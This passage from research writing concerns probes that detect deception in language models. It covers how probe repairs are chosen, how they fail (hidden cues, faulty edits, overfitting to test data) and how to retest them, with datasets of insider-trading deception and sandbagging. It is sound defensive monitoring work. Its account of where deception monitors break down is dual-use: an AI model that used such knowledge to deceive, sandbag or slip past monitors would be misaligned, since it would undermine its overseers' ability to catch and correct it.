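A tester may know only that a probe fails on new data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, by Daniel Yoo and Adrians Skapars, describes a repair that needs neither a named cue nor examples from the new data. For each of the 100 principal components of the role-play data, GPT-5-mini reads the eight examples at either end, describes the contrast between them, and rates from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The researchers prompted it to give low ratings to surface cues and task-specific phrasing. The highest rating was 6, and they retrained the probe on the 19 components that got it in both of two runs.

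| Test data | Original probe | 19 chosen components | Upper bound | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

The upper bound comes from the search described earlier, which used test labels. Two controls suggest that the descriptions helped. The 19 components with the most variation did much worse, and so did the 81 that the language model had not chosen.

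The features that the original probe weighted most, such as those for explicit denials and forceful phrasing, did not transfer well. An ablation test that removes the strongest evidence first would remove these early, so the features it removes are good candidates to leave out of the repaired detector.

The ratings are rough, though. Two components that both contrast denial with admission got a 3 and a 6. A component about medical leave also got a 3, although the search with labels chose it for both insider-trading reports and sandbagging. Either the language model rated it too low or the search picked it by luck. The role-play data contained only 59 honest examples, and all the tests used one model, so Yoo and Skapars have shown that the approach can work, but not yet how often.

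Another option is to use several specialized detectors instead of one. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes with different pairs of instructions, each contrasting honesty with one type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of training facts for 2.5%. In the comparison described earlier, the best universal probe improved the average AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best of 16 specialized probes for each dataset improved it by 0.108.

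The larger figure is an upper bound, because choosing the best probe required the test labels. Someone monitoring a model in use has no such labels and may not know which type of deception to expect. The smaller figure is closer to what a user could get, although the researchers chose the universal probe using 50 examples from each of three test datasets, which they then left out of the scoring.

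They also tested whether knowing the type of deception in advance helps. On generated examples of each type, the probe for that type was among the best three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the standard probe in 12. Specialization therefore helps someone worried about one particular kind of deception. Running all 16 probes at once is less attractive because their false alarms add up. If each probe flagged 1% of honest answers, independently of the others, together they would flag 15%. The real figure would be lower because many of the probes' scores are strongly correlated.

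More varied training data can also help when the cue is unknown, as it did when Kumar added new writing styles. It isn't always enough, since seven standard remedies failed to close the gap between datasets that Fomin reported. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes for cyberattack requests needed both diverse data and a different design to work across a broad range of prompts.

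Part of their problem was prompt length, which affects any probe that averages its scores over a text. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 50 are harmful and score 5, and the rest score −0.1. The average is −0.07, so the probe classifies the prompt as harmless. The same 50 tokens in a prompt of 100 would give an average of 2.45. Kramár and colleagues replaced averages with maximums, which removes this dependence on length without requiring long training examples. They also had a language model classify the 8% of prompts on which a probe was least certain. Together, the probe and the language model made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Neither change helped much against attackers who adapt to the probe.

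### How a repair can fail

**The detector relies on another cue.** Removing one cue can make a detector worse on some texts, because cues sometimes cancel each other's errors. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows this for a linear classifier whose cues are independent within each class. A cue that points to the right label with probability *ρ* adds ln(*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)) to the score when it is right and subtracts the same amount when it is wrong. Suppose meaning is right 88% of the time, length 95% and negation 82%. They then add or subtract 2.0, 2.9 and 1.5. The table shows the total for answers whose meaning points to the right label. The detector is right when the total is above zero.

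| Answer | No repair | Negation removed | Length removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues point the right way | 6.4 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Only negation misleads | 3.4 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| Only length misleads | 0.6 | −0.9 | 3.5 |
| Both cues mislead | −2.4 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

Removing negation breaks the detector on answers where only length misleads, because negation had been outweighing length there. The worst group's score still improves, from −2.4 to −0.9, and Alavi proves that in this model that score can never fall as a repair covers more cues. Removing length fixes all four groups, although the detector still uses negation. A repair is sufficient once meaning outweighs all the remaining cues combined, so it makes sense to start with the strongest cue. In simulations, the theory correctly predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in accuracy. Image networks showed similar effects, but real cues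 overlap, and a language model's activations may not follow the rule as closely.

**The real signal goes with the cue.** One common repair trains the detector on edited texts in which the cue varies and the label stays the same. Some edits will change the meaning by mistake. If an editor removes "not" from a false answer and makes it true, the label still says "deceptive", and the detector learns that meaning is unreliable. With one cue left uncovered, Alavi's result says that the repaired detector is right in every group only if the share of faulty edits stays below

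*δ*\* = (*p* − *ρ*) / (2*p* − 1),

where *p* is how often meaning is right and *ρ* how often the remaining cue is. With length covered and negation left, the limit is (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.76, or 8%. Covering negation as well raises it to 50%. The first limit can be hard to meet. When a person checked Ravuru and Srivastava's edits on MultiNLI, 5 of 50, or 10%, had failed to keep the correct label.

The limit can be far lower if the remaining cue matches the label perfectly and the detector fits every training example. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. Penalizing large weights let the classifier tolerate some faulty edits again.

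**The repair is overfitted to the test data.** A tester who tries many repairs and keeps the one that scores best on the test data will see an improvement even if none of them works. Suppose the AUROC on a test set has a standard error of 0.03, and the errors for different repairs are independent. The best of 20 worthless repairs will appear to raise the AUROC by about 0.056 on average. For comparison, Natarajan and colleagues' universal probe gained 0.032. Using the test data to choose the number of features to remove, the layer or the threshold has the same effect.

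### Testing the repaired detector

To catch all three failures, a retest needs a new ablation curve, newly edited texts and a dataset that was not used to find the cue or choose the repair.

1. Before starting the repair, set aside a labelled dataset from a different source. Write down which scores would count as success.
2. Finish the repair, including all choices of settings and threshold, on other data.
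3. Run the whole ablation loop on the old and the repaired detector, with the same texts, step size and random controls. Rank the features again for the repaired detector.
4. Edit texts that neither the original test nor the repair used. In some pairs change the cue and keep the meaning, and in others change the meaning and keep the cue. Have a person check a random sample.
5. Score the untouched dataset once. Report AUROC, the results at the chosen threshold, and accuracy for each combination of label and known cue that has enough examples.

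Removing the old cue in step 3 should now make little difference. If the repaired detector's curve still falls steeply, the tester can check which features cause the fall to see whether the detector now relies on another shallow cue. A flatter curve is encouraging, but it can also mean that copies of the old cue remain, so the tester should also remove correlated features as a group.

Step 4 distinguishes a successful repair from a destructive one. The earlier detector added 3 points for suspicious phrasing and 1 for harmful meaning. After a good repair, changing the phrasing might move the score by 0.2, while changing the meaning would still move it by 1. If changing the meaning moved it by only 0.1, the repair would also have removed most of the detector's response to harmful meaning. Some repairs shrink or stretch all the scores, so the tester should divide each detector's scores by their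 standard deviation before comparing them. If the repair involved training on edited texts, a different model or a person should write the new edits, because the detector may have learned to recognize the first editor's style.

Alavi also gives a way to turn such edits into a guarantee. With one type of edit, the detector's error rate on texts with the cue changed is, with 95% confidence, at most

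*e* + *s* + (*c* + *s*) / (1 − *d*).

Here *e* is the error rate on ordinary labelled texts, *c* is the share of edits that change the verdict, and *d* is an upper limit on the share of faulty edits, from a manual audit. The allowance for chance, *s*, is 0.045 with 1,000 texts and 1,000 edits. If *e* is 8%, *c* is 3% and *d* is 10%, the guaranteed limit is 21%. With 10,000 of each, it falls to 14%. The guarantee holds only if the check on the edits does not favour some kinds of text over others, and it does not cover cues that nobody edited. It also requires data not used in the search for cues.

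The untouched dataset in step 5 is the only part of the retest that can expose a cue nobody has thought of. If the detector fails and the tester reads through its errors on that dataset to plan another repair, the next retest needs a new dataset, because the old one will have influenced the repair.
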